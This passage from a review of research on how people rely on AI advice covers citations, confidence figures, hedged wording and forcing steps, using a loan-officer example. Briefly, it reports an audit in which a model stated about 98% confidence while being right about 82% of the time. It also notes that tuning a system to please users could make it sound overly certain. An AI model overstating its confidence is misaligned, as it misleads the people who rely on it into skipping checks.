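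Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail than with ordinary citations (3.68 compared with 4.22 on a seven-point scale), but they didn't edit its text more. The similarity between the original draft and the final version, where 1 means no changes, averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary citations. Similarity is a crude measure of reliance, since correcting one wrong figure in a 300-word draft would leave it above 0.99. An unchanged draft could also mean that a participant had checked everything and found it correct.

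The participants' comments suggest that many had not. They had about 20 minutes for each draft, the system was slow, and more than half mentioned the lack of time. One wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Participants also rated PaperTrail as less usable than ordinary citations, and some found the screen cluttered.

Some claims come from a calculation rather than a document. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot reporting that 31.3% of an online shop's mobile visitors from South Africa abandoned their purchases. When the user points at the figure, a panel shows that 67.3% of these visitors put something in their basket and 36% went on to the checkout, a difference of 31.3 percentage points.

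In one experiment, 90 people in three groups rated the accuracy of ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The researchers had planted errors in four of the statements.

| What people saw with each statement | Average rating of right statements | Average rating of wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| The program code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| The linked calculation | 2.79 | −2.17 |

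People who saw only the statements rated the wrong ones higher than the right ones. The group that also saw linked calculations did not appear to have this problem, but its interface marked every wrong claim in red, so the rating of −2.17 mainly shows that people believe a warning. Outside an experiment, the system would have to find the errors before it could mark them.

The result for code is better evidence that seeing the work helps, because nothing in the code drew attention to the errors. Ratings of wrong statements were still 1.6 points lower than with no support, even though 16 of the 30 people shown code were beginners at programming or had never programmed. The experiment measured only ratings, so it doesn't show what people would have decided based on the statements.

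Some errors are hard to see even in a clear calculation. In one planted error, a figure labeled as the share of traffic from email for customers aged 45 to 70 covered customers of all ages. Without the red marking, a reader would have to notice that a step was missing.

### Time, unopened links and bad sources

Reading evidence takes longer than reading an explanation. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 2.53 minutes on each claim with the Wikipedia passages and 1.01 minutes with the explanation, a difference of about two and a half hours over 100 claims. With the passages, they would make about 4 more right decisions where GPT-3.5 was wrong, but about 6 fewer where it was right. People given both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, so adding the explanation didn't save time. Si and colleagues still consider the passages more reliable than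 explanations, especially where following a wrong answer could have serious consequences.

People can avoid this drawback by not reading. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. Links can still affect decisions. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources lowered agreement with wrong answers, though most participants never opened one. Warren and colleagues suggest that the credibility of the linked sites may explain this better than their content. If so, attaching a respected site's address to a false claim could make the claim more convincing.

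The evidence may also be incomplete. The ten passages that Si and colleagues provided contained everything needed to check a claim in 81.5% of cases. GPT-3.5 wrote its explanations from the same passages, and its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 67.6% when something was missing. So people were more likely to lack the evidence they needed when the explanation was wrong. It is also easy to draw the wrong conclusion from a missing fact. For example, a participant who found only a couple of Bee Gees tours in the passages accepted the false claim that the band had toured eleven times.

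Citations can be wrong as well. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite research showing that language models sometimes invent sources or misrepresent real ones. Kim and colleagues used only genuine links, and Warren and colleagues told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable, so neither experiment shows how people handle bad citations. If the system cites a page of the bakery's accounts that doesn't mention the debt, the citation looks the same as a correct one until an officer opens the page. The officer then has to search the rest of the accounts or give up.

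## Does it help to tell users how sure the system is, or how it did before?

A loan officer who opened every citation would spend most of the day confirming correct ones. If the screen marked the recommendations most likely to be wrong, the officer could check those and leave the rest. The mark could show how sure the system is of each recommendation, or how often it was right in earlier cases.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

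When the whole answer is one token, such as "refuse" or a letter in a multiple-choice test, the model's probability for that token can serve as the confidence figure. For a four-paragraph answer, the token probabilities give only the chance of that exact wording, and a very likely continuation of the text can still be false. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in *I'm Not Sure, But* that users probably want to know the chance that the answer is correct.

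Software can also ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If the system recommends refusal in nine runs out of ten, the figure is 90%. This avoids the problem of differences in wording, but it takes ten times the computation, and a person or another model has to judge whether long answers agree. It also misses mistakes that the model repeats, such as misreading the bakery's debt the same way in every run.

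The cheapest method is to ask the model for a number, though the number need not match its internal probabilities or its results.

A system can also show the disagreement itself. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three passages by ChatGPT about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. People who read conflicting passages thought the AI was less capable and better understood what they had read. Both effects were larger with two passages than with three. The experiment tested comprehension, so it doesn't show whether people would have made better decisions.

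### Calibrated figures and useful ones

Suppose the system advises on 100 applications and is right on 80. It is right on 54 of the 60 with tidy accounts and 26 of the 40 with messy accounts. The table shows four sets of figures that could appear next to the same advice, and gives the calibration error and discrimination score for each, the measures Steyvers and colleagues used.

| Confidence shown | Calibration error | Discrimination score |
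|---|---|---|
| 90% on tidy accounts, 65% on messy ones | 0 | 0.69 |
| 99% on tidy accounts, 95% on messy ones | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| 80% on everything | 0 | 0.50 |
| 98% on everything | 0.18 | 0.50 |

An officer with time to check 40 applications could use the 90% and 65% figures to pick the messy ones, which contain 14 of the 20 errors. If every application were marked "80%", the officer would have to pick 40 at random, which would contain 8 errors on average, even though that figure is perfectly calibrated. The 99% and 95% figures are badly overconfident but rank the applications the same way as the 90% and 65% figures. An officer who had learned that 95% really means 65% could use them just as well, but one who believed them would probably check nothing.

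### How well calibrated are current models?

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found large differences between models in accuracy and calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.07. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, was nearly as accurate (74.5%) but had twice the calibration error. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model at 83%, with an error of 0.09, while the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 55% of the time, with an error of 0.34. A human tester was better calibrated than any of the models.

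The results also depend on the task. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models filled gaps in proofs and rated their confidence. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had average errors of 0.12 to 0.13, and GPT-5.2 was almost perfectly calibrated at the highest level of confidence, with an error of 0.008. Most of the other models were badly overconfident when they reported high confidence, which is when a user would be most likely to skip checking.

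A later OpenAI model did much worse on a different task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a September audit of question-answering AI agents, found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. On questions with buried evidence, it stated at least 90% confidence in 118 of its 123 answers, including 22 of the 26 it got wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, though mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Both companies have since released newer models.

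### Why an accurate figure may not improve decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an early experiment with a conventional predictive model. Seventy-two people predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more, first alone and then with the model's help. Half also saw a confidence figure, such as "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". The researchers had checked that these figures matched the model's actual results.

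Showing people the model's confidence figure changed their behaviour as intended. When confidence was above 80%, people who saw the figure switched to the model's answer more often than people who didn't. Below 60%, they seemed to switch slightly less often. People who didn't see the figure switched about equally often at every level of confidence. But final decisions were no more accurate with the figure than without it.

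One reason is that the participants found the same cases hard as the model did. They were right 65% of the time alone, compared with the model's 75%, and they were less accurate than the model even where its confidence was low. In a yes-or-no decision, overriding the model pays only if the person is right in more than half of the disagreements. Suppose the system is right on 55% of the messiest applications, the officer alone would be right on 52%, and their mistakes are unrelated:

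officer right, system wrong = 0.52 × 0.45 = 23.4% of cases

system right, officer wrong = 0.48 × 0.55 = 26.4% of cases

The officer is right in 47% of the disagreements and would still do better to follow the system. At high confidence there was little to gain either, because people and the model seldom disagreed. A confidence figure could help more if the person had information the model lacked. Zhang and colleagues tried to create this situation by withholding marital status from the model and telling participants so. This made no significant difference, perhaps because the model was almost as accurate without marital status.

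*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) tested ways of presenting uncertainty in skin-cancer screening. Participants were right in only 53% of cases before they saw the AI's advice. The advice made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. When the AI was unsure, they had too little ability to judge the images themselves.

Results elsewhere are slightly more favourable. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) used three datasets, one of them on credit in Germany. People were slightly more accurate when they saw uncertainty information with the predictions than when they saw predictions alone, but the difference was only just statistically significant. Their confidence in their own answers also matched their accuracy better.

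A confidence figure describes the system's reliability but not the user's. In Cohen and colleagues' first puzzle experiment, the odds that people would adopt a conflicting recommendation fell by about 42% for each extra point of confidence in their own answer, on a five-point scale. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in a fact-checking experiment that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgment. People also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in that experiment let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction, although nobody would then check the AI's confident mistakes.

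### Confident mistakes

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when stated confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on half the puzzles. The label matched the advice's accuracy on eight puzzles (high confidence on right advice or low confidence on wrong advice), was reversed on seven, and was medium on the other five.

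After people saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the confidence label fitted the advice ("high" for right, "low" for wrong) and by 2 points when it didn't. People who started with the right answer were more likely to switch to wrong advice if it was labelled "high", and those who started with a wrong answer mostly kept it when right advice was labelled "low". Everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may account for some of the gap.

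Participants rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the confidence label was appropriate made a much smaller difference (2.21 against 2.09). A company that adjusted its system to please users could therefore end up making it sound more certain than it should.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

A chatbot can express doubt in words. In September 2023, Kim and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional search engine that was right on four of the eight questions. For two of these groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like...").

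| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI significantly less often, and were right significantly more often, than people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that wording matters, although the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure.

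Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group complicates that conclusion:

| Hedge | Accuracy when the AI was right, without and with the hedge | Accuracy when the AI was wrong, without and with the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2%, 89.2% | 43.6%, 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8%, 83.1% | 32.8%, 48.0% |

In this comparison, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect on hedged answers. But people who saw first-person hedges also did better on unhedged wrong answers, at 43.6% compared with 33.0% for people who never saw hedges. Reading "I'm not sure" on some answers may have made them warier of all answers. It also made them less keen to use the system again.

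The hedges in this experiment carried no information, because the researchers had placed them at random. In ordinary use, their value depends on which answers get them. A first-person hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 when the AI was right. If the chance that an answer is right is p, the hedge helps when:

8.4 × (1 − p) > 3.0 × p

This holds when p is below about 74%, or below about 57% for the impersonal hedge. Both figures are rough, but hedging every answer from a system that is right 90% of the time would probably do more harm than good.

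Small differences in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I am sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Kim and colleagues' participants still agreed with about 70% of hedged answers, perhaps because each hedge came before a full response with reasons and links.

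Expressing doubt in words may also encourage people to check answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. Sohn, Hong and Park (2025) reported a much larger effect in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*. Participants opened the citation for 70% of answers with "I'm not sure" and 30% of answers without it. When they opened the citation, they accepted 58% of answers if it was relevant and 16% if it was unrelated.

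However, this was a pilot study with six participants, and its figures are odd. The totals imply that participants who didn't open the citation accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated citation but only about 62% of answers with a relevant one, even though they hadn't read either source. The increase in checking is plausible, but a larger experiment is needed to measure its size.

Showing people which parts of an answer are uncertain could in principle save them effort. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, compared uncertainty shown for single tokens, for relations within the answer and for the whole answer. Token-level marks made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting errors. Marks on relations led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking. An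 uncertainty score for the whole answer made people less confident in their final decisions.

### Overall accuracy and similar cases

A system can show its record instead of reporting its confidence. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Wang and colleagues (2026) concluded from a study of 272 people that stating a system's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing its performance on similar past cases did. They say the record on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was confident and wrong, and they recommend such displays for doctors.

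*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) reports the underlying experiment, which involved members of the public and a conventional model that predicted whether people in California earned more than $80,000. The model was right in 80% of cases. To find similar cases, the researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to group people by where the first model tended to go wrong. The screen then showed the first model's accuracy for the relevant group, for example 82.5%.

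| What people saw | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Advice only | 79.0% |
| Advice and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Advice and the model's confidence | 82.5% |
| Advice and accuracy in similar cases | 81.5% |

Confidence scores did at least as well as the system's record on similar cases, a finding the later article's summary leaves out. People shown either one did significantly better than people with no AI, but the researchers had recruited the no-AI group separately. Compared with advice alone, the gain was 3.5 points for confidence scores and 2.5 for the record on similar cases. Judging by the paper's standard errors, chance could easily explain the 2.5-point gain.

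The claim about confident mistakes also needs qualifying, because only four of the model's eight errors came with a misleadingly high confidence figure. The other four came with a low one, which was a useful warning. The next table shows how each display multiplied the odds that people followed the advice, compared with advice alone.

| Advice | With confidence | With accuracy in similar cases |
|---|---|---|
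| Right | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Wrong, low figure | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wrong, high figure | 2.8 | 1.9 |

When the model was wrong, people followed it more often if they saw a high confidence score or a strong record on similar cases than if they saw no figure. The record may have misled people less than the confidence score, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These participants gained more from confidence scores than Zhang and colleagues' did, even though both experiments used census data on income. The most likely explanation is that these participants were better at the task. They were right 78% of the time without AI, almost as often as the model, so they could reasonably rely on their own judgment when the confidence score was low.

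Showing the overall accuracy figure raised the odds of following right and wrong advice by about a third each, though the increase for wrong advice could be due to chance. The figure may have added little because everyone learned after each decision whether they had been right, so people without it could estimate it themselves. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* reports that in the few studies that gave people feedback, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone. It also cites evidence that people handle probabilities better when they experience them than when they read about them. An overall figure might therefore matter more to a loan officer, who seldom finds out which decisions were right. But telling people the AI's record is not always enough, since Cohen and colleagues did so in their puzzle study and participants still did far worse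 than the AI.

### Tasks without a track record

Reporting how well a system did on similar cases requires a rule for what counts as similar. The decision tree could compare applicants by age, occupation and hours worked, but a generative system may receive accounts, a business plan and a question in the officer's own words. Two bakeries might seem similar even though the model misreads a scanned balance sheet from one of them.

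Reporting accuracy separately for each correct answer creates a different problem. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), people used a model to judge whether statements agreed with a non-disclosure agreement. The instructions gave the model's accuracy as 93% for statements that agreed with the contract, 90% for statements the contract did not discuss and 75% for statements that contradicted it. This was useful because the model's confidence scores did not clearly track its accuracy, even after calibration. But the three groups are also the three possible answers, so users have to know the answer, or trust the model's, to know which figure applies.

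Accuracy figures based on only a few past cases are imprecise. If the system was right on 8 of 10 similar applications, its true accuracy on such cases could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. With 80 right out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%, but a bank may not have 100 past bakery applications with known outcomes. If the vendor replaces the model, the record describes a system the bank no longer uses.

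A system's good record in one setting may not carry over to another, so users who rely on that record can be misled. In *Can We Trust AI Agents in the Supermarket?* (2026), two AI agents judged the sugar content of products from photographs. They were right in 80 of 90 trials (89%) with products from Australia, Kazakhstan and the United States, but in only 25 of 42 (60%) with Swedish products, which was close to chance.

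For ordinary business loans, the bank could build a record by running the current system on old applications whose outcomes it knows, provided the prompt doesn't reveal those outcomes. The bank has no old applications for a kind of loan it has never made. The output can still include a 90% confidence figure, and repeated runs can still give the same recommendation, but nobody has checked how often such recommendations are right. The officer would need to check more of the first recommendations by hand and record the results.

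## Does it help to make people think before they see or accept the answer?

A loan officer who intends to check a recommendation can still read it, find it sensible and move on without opening the accounts. The bank could design the screen to make the officer think first. For example, the officer might have to enter a decision before seeing the system's, wait half a minute for the recommendation, or click to request it. Researchers call steps like these cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's first impression. It assumes that people can often evaluate advice but seldom make the effort.

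### Choosing an ingredient

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from about ten options, and then chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others either had to click to see them, make their own decision first and then revise it, or wait 30 seconds. Results did not differ significantly between these three forcing designs, so the table combines them.

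| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. It also made almost no difference to accuracy across all meals. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, the figures imply that when it was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its advice immediately and 67% of the time with forcing. That loss of about 5 percentage points on three-quarters of the meals nearly cancelled out the 19-point gain on the rest. The loss is a rough estimate and could be due to chance.

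The evidence only partly supports the paper's claim that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but average trust (3.72 against 3.91) and willingness to use the system (3.62 against 3.78) did not differ significantly. People who trusted and liked their system more also did worse when the AI was wrong, but this correlation could simply mean that trusting people follow more advice.

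The researchers also measured "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys mental effort, and used it to split participants in half. When the AI was wrong, forcing people to think raised the share of correct ingredient choices from 8% to 29% in the half that enjoyed effort more and from 9% to 26% in the other half. The gap was wider for the complete decision, which also included choosing the best replacement. The half that enjoyed effort more improved from 2% to 11%, while the other half's rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant. The half that gained more also liked forcing less than immediate advice, while the other half showed no significant preference.

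### A disclaimer, highlighted words and a missing answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three measures with advice from the language model GPT-4o. Their 400 participants answered two hard LSAT questions with five options each and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, saw the advice, and answered again. Answering first already makes people think before they see the advice, so the experiment shows what other measures add to that.

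One group saw ordinary advice with reasons. A second saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it. A third saw uncertain words highlighted in red or pink, based on the probability the model had given each token. The fourth saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it. On the jar questions, they saw the steps of the estimate and had to do the last calculation themselves.

The table gives the LSAT results for cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. The last column divides the first percentage by the second, so a ratio of 1 would mean people followed right and wrong advice equally often.

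| Advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three measures made people follow wrong advice less often, but highlighting and leaving out the answer also seemed to make them follow right advice less often, though those drops were not statistically significant on the LSAT questions. The evidence from the jar estimates was clearer. When the final figure was missing, the share of people who moved at all towards advice that was worse than their own estimate fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards better advice also fell, from 91% to 67%.

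These measures made advice look less certain or take more work to use, but they didn't add evidence about whether it was right. The highlighting, for example, showed how likely each word was, not whether the statement was true. Leaving out the answer means people have to do as much work to use right advice as wrong advice.

Participants answered only 36% of the LSAT questions correctly before they saw any advice, so many who rejected a wrong answer kept a different wrong one. Bo and colleagues count this as appropriate reliance because following the advice would not have helped. Accuracy after advice was 46% overall and did not differ significantly between ordinary advice and any of the three measures.

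The disclaimer significantly improved the ratio on the LSAT questions but not for the jars, and no other measure improved it significantly on either task. The warning on the LSAT questions therefore changed behaviour, although Blanchard and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour. However, the result comes from two questions and was one of 12 such comparisons across the two tasks, so it could easily be due to chance.

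Across all groups, people's confidence on the LSAT questions rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one. Within individual groups, the difference was significant only for highlighting. Bo and colleagues did not test why. Perhaps people assumed that the unhighlighted words had been checked, so a wrong argument with few pink words looked safer than it would have without highlighting. With the disclaimer, however, confidence rose less when people followed wrong advice than when they followed right advice.

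The payment scheme may have affected all these figures. Participants could earn a bonus for a right answer at each stage, so an unsure participant could give different answers before and after the advice to improve their chance of earning at least one bonus.

### Questions about the system's plan

Systems can also make people think after they see the answer but before they accept it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which questions prompting people to reason about a language model's answer helped them spot flawed claims. For longer work, many systems now show a plan of their proposed steps. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions about such plans.

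In one study, 214 participants reviewed a plan and a draft for each of five writing projects, three of which contained planted errors. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan. Another considered how the result would change if a key step were different. A third did both, and a control group did neither. People who examined assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who considered a changed step missed the most.

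The researchers conclude that questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. But in a simple comparison, the two kinds of question differed significantly only from each other, not from having no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and projects, the odds of an accurate review were less than half as high with questions about assumptions as with none. That analysis also reverses the difference between projects with and without errors, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards in it. If so, the questions about assumptions helped more than the simple comparison suggests; otherwise, the two analyses conflict.

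Participants found the combination of both kinds of question the most helpful, though it had no significant effect on how many errors they missed.

### Commenting on the person's own reasoning

A system could also leave out the recommendation. The loan officer would write, "Refuse, because the debt due in spring is too large", and the system would comment on that reasoning, perhaps by pointing to a contract that will bring in cash before the debt is due.

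*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with ordinary recommendations. Twenty-one people, most of them experienced investors, managed a portfolio for a fictional, rather cautious 40-year-old, choosing among 31 funds on a simulated trading platform. They made one round of trades alone and then one with each of two assistants based on GPT-4o. RecommendAI suggested funds to buy or sell. With ExtendAI, participants wrote a plan with their reasons, and the assistant inserted its comments into the text in bold.

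| | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the decision | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Funds examined | 19.7 | 12.9 |
| Increase in countries represented | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Confident before seeing the outcome | 67% | 86% |
| Satisfied after seeing the outcome | 67% | 43% |
| Said it gave them new insights | 52% | 67% |

With ExtendAI, people examined more funds and spread their money over slightly more countries. The study describes the outcomes as slightly better, but results varied widely between participants, and the balance between industries improved slightly more with RecommendAI. Because the study was exploratory, it included no significance tests.

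The researchers suggest that the gap between confidence and later satisfaction with RecommendAI may be a form of overreliance. But satisfaction depended on how the funds performed, using prices the researchers had invented, and even a sensible investment can lose money. They also planted no errors, so the study can't show whether either assistant helped people catch wrong advice.

Comments on a person's own plan can also reinforce a mistake. One participant admitted to "looking for sentences confirming my strategy", and another worried about becoming overconfident when the assistant agreed. People who had already settled on a plan got less from the comments than those still deciding. If both the officer and the system had misread the bakery's debt as £400,000, the system's comments might make the officer more confident about refusing.

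Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, argues that people often can't work effectively with a recommendation they had no part in producing, particularly when it is wrong. They have to reason backwards from the conclusion to the evidence. Zhang would have the system help with the steps that lead to a decision and introduce any recommendation towards the end. Zhang calls this support for the decision process, and ExtendAI is an example of it.

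Zhang and Reicherts describe a test of this idea with professional pilots who had to choose an airport for a diverted flight. One version of the system kept an up-to-date table of nearby airports and highlighted possible problems at each. Pilots accepted this version better than direct recommendations, overrelied on it less, and took about as long to decide. They decided faster only when they had both the table and a recommendation. For the bakery, a similar system might gather the debts, due dates and expected income in one place and flag a month when cash would run short.

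The case against recommendations is weaker when the system is much more accurate than the person. Participants in the investment study also found RecommendAI's suggestions fresher and easier to act on, and 11 of the 21 preferred it. This nearly even split differs from earlier findings that people generally prefer less demanding systems. Reicherts and colleagues think realistic tasks reveal a group of users who want to stay involved.

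### Correcting people's view of their own ability

People who overrate themselves may reject good advice however the screen presents it. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) studied this in connection with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who are poor at a task tend to overestimate how well they do it. Their 249 participants answered two sets of six logic questions, first alone and then with advice that was right on four questions in each set. After each set, they estimated how many of their final answers were right.

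On the first set, people who overestimated their score were right 45% of the time and switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 61% and 53% for those who estimated their score correctly. He et al. conclude that overestimating oneself leads to underreliance. But rejecting the advice could also have led to the overestimates. The advice was usually right, so people who rejected it tended to score lower, and a person with a lower score is more likely to have guessed too high.

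Half the participants took a short tutorial between the two sets. They answered four questions, learned which answers were right, and read why any wrong choice was wrong. Among those who had misjudged their first score, the average error in their estimates then fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. People who had overestimated themselves improved from 46% to 51%, though this could be due to chance. Those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%. He et al. suggest that the tutorial made this second group wrongly believe they were better than the AI.

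Luck is a simpler explanation for much of this. Someone who expects to get four questions right and gets five by luck counts as an underestimator, and will probably score lower next time with or without a tutorial. Likewise, someone who counts as an overestimator because of bad luck will probably improve. These before-and-after comparisons included only people who took the tutorial. When the researchers compared everyone who took it with everyone who didn't, accuracy on the second set did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think the tutorial helped one group or harmed the other.

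Training can instead teach people about the system. He and colleagues cite an experiment by Chiang and a colleague in which a brief session made people aware that a model might perform worse on some kinds of data. They then overrelied less on its advice about data unlike the examples it had learned from. Such training gives people a reason to doubt particular answers, which a general disclaimer does not. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the tutorial study, concludes that misjudging an AI's competence can cause overreliance, while misjudging one's own can cause underreliance. If so, a bank might need to correct both misjudgments. Both training experiments used predictive models with a fixed set of answers, so they don't show how well such training would work for a system that writes free text, such as four paragraphs about a bakery.

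### Time, annoyance and repeated use

The added time depends heavily on the design. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the disclaimer added little reading time, but leaving out the final figure for the jars nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their first answer. People also rated the advice as less helpful with any of the three measures, and as less accurate with highlighting. ExtendAI took about nine minutes longer per decision than RecommendAI, mostly because people had to write out their plan. At that rate, 100 loan applications would take about 15 hours longer.

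People may find interruptions harder to accept in writing and similar work. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that most measures against overreliance target choices between right and wrong answers. Fewer address tools for writing and similar tasks, where people want to keep going without a break.

There is less evidence from everyday settings. Bo and colleagues cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance from a language model. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical research in which forcing steps improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did. These results suggest the benefits can extend beyond online experiments, but they don't show how long the benefits last with a generative adviser.

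Fading is a particular concern because people can become less vigilant even when they aren't tired. Zhang and Reicherts report that overreliance on an AI's recommendations grew with repeated use, even when people used it only in short sessions spread over a longer period. They did not test whether forcing would have prevented this. The ingredient experiment took about 15 minutes and Bo and colleagues' about 10, so neither could show whether people get used to the extra step. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a disclaimer that appears on every answer, as they ignore repeated false alarms. An officer who has to enter a decision before seeing the system's recommendation could likewise start typing "refuse" every time just to get to it.

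Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This could annoy people less and lead them to reject fewer correct recommendations. The system described earlier is right on 90% of applications with tidy accounts and 65% of those with messy ones. If forcing had the same effects as in the ingredient experiment, it would raise the officer's accuracy by about 3 points on messy accounts and lower it by about 3 points on tidy ones. The bank would therefore do better to require a first decision only for messy accounts, provided it knows from past cases that the system tends to go wrong on them.

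## Does professional expertise protect people from wrong advice?

Making the loan officer decide first helps only if the officer's judgment is good. An officer who has lent to bakeries for twenty years might see that £400,000 is far too much debt for one small shop, while a new recruit might not. Most experiments on AI advice use puzzles, trivia or predictions that have nothing to do with participants' jobs, so they can't show how much professional knowledge helps. Medicine has better evidence, because researchers have tested AI advice on doctors, medical students and the public.

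### Skin conditions

Xu, Hu and colleagues tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Members of the public judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. They received advice from a conventional image classifier, which was right on ten of the twelve. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images.

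| Shown with the prediction | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| GPT-4V's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

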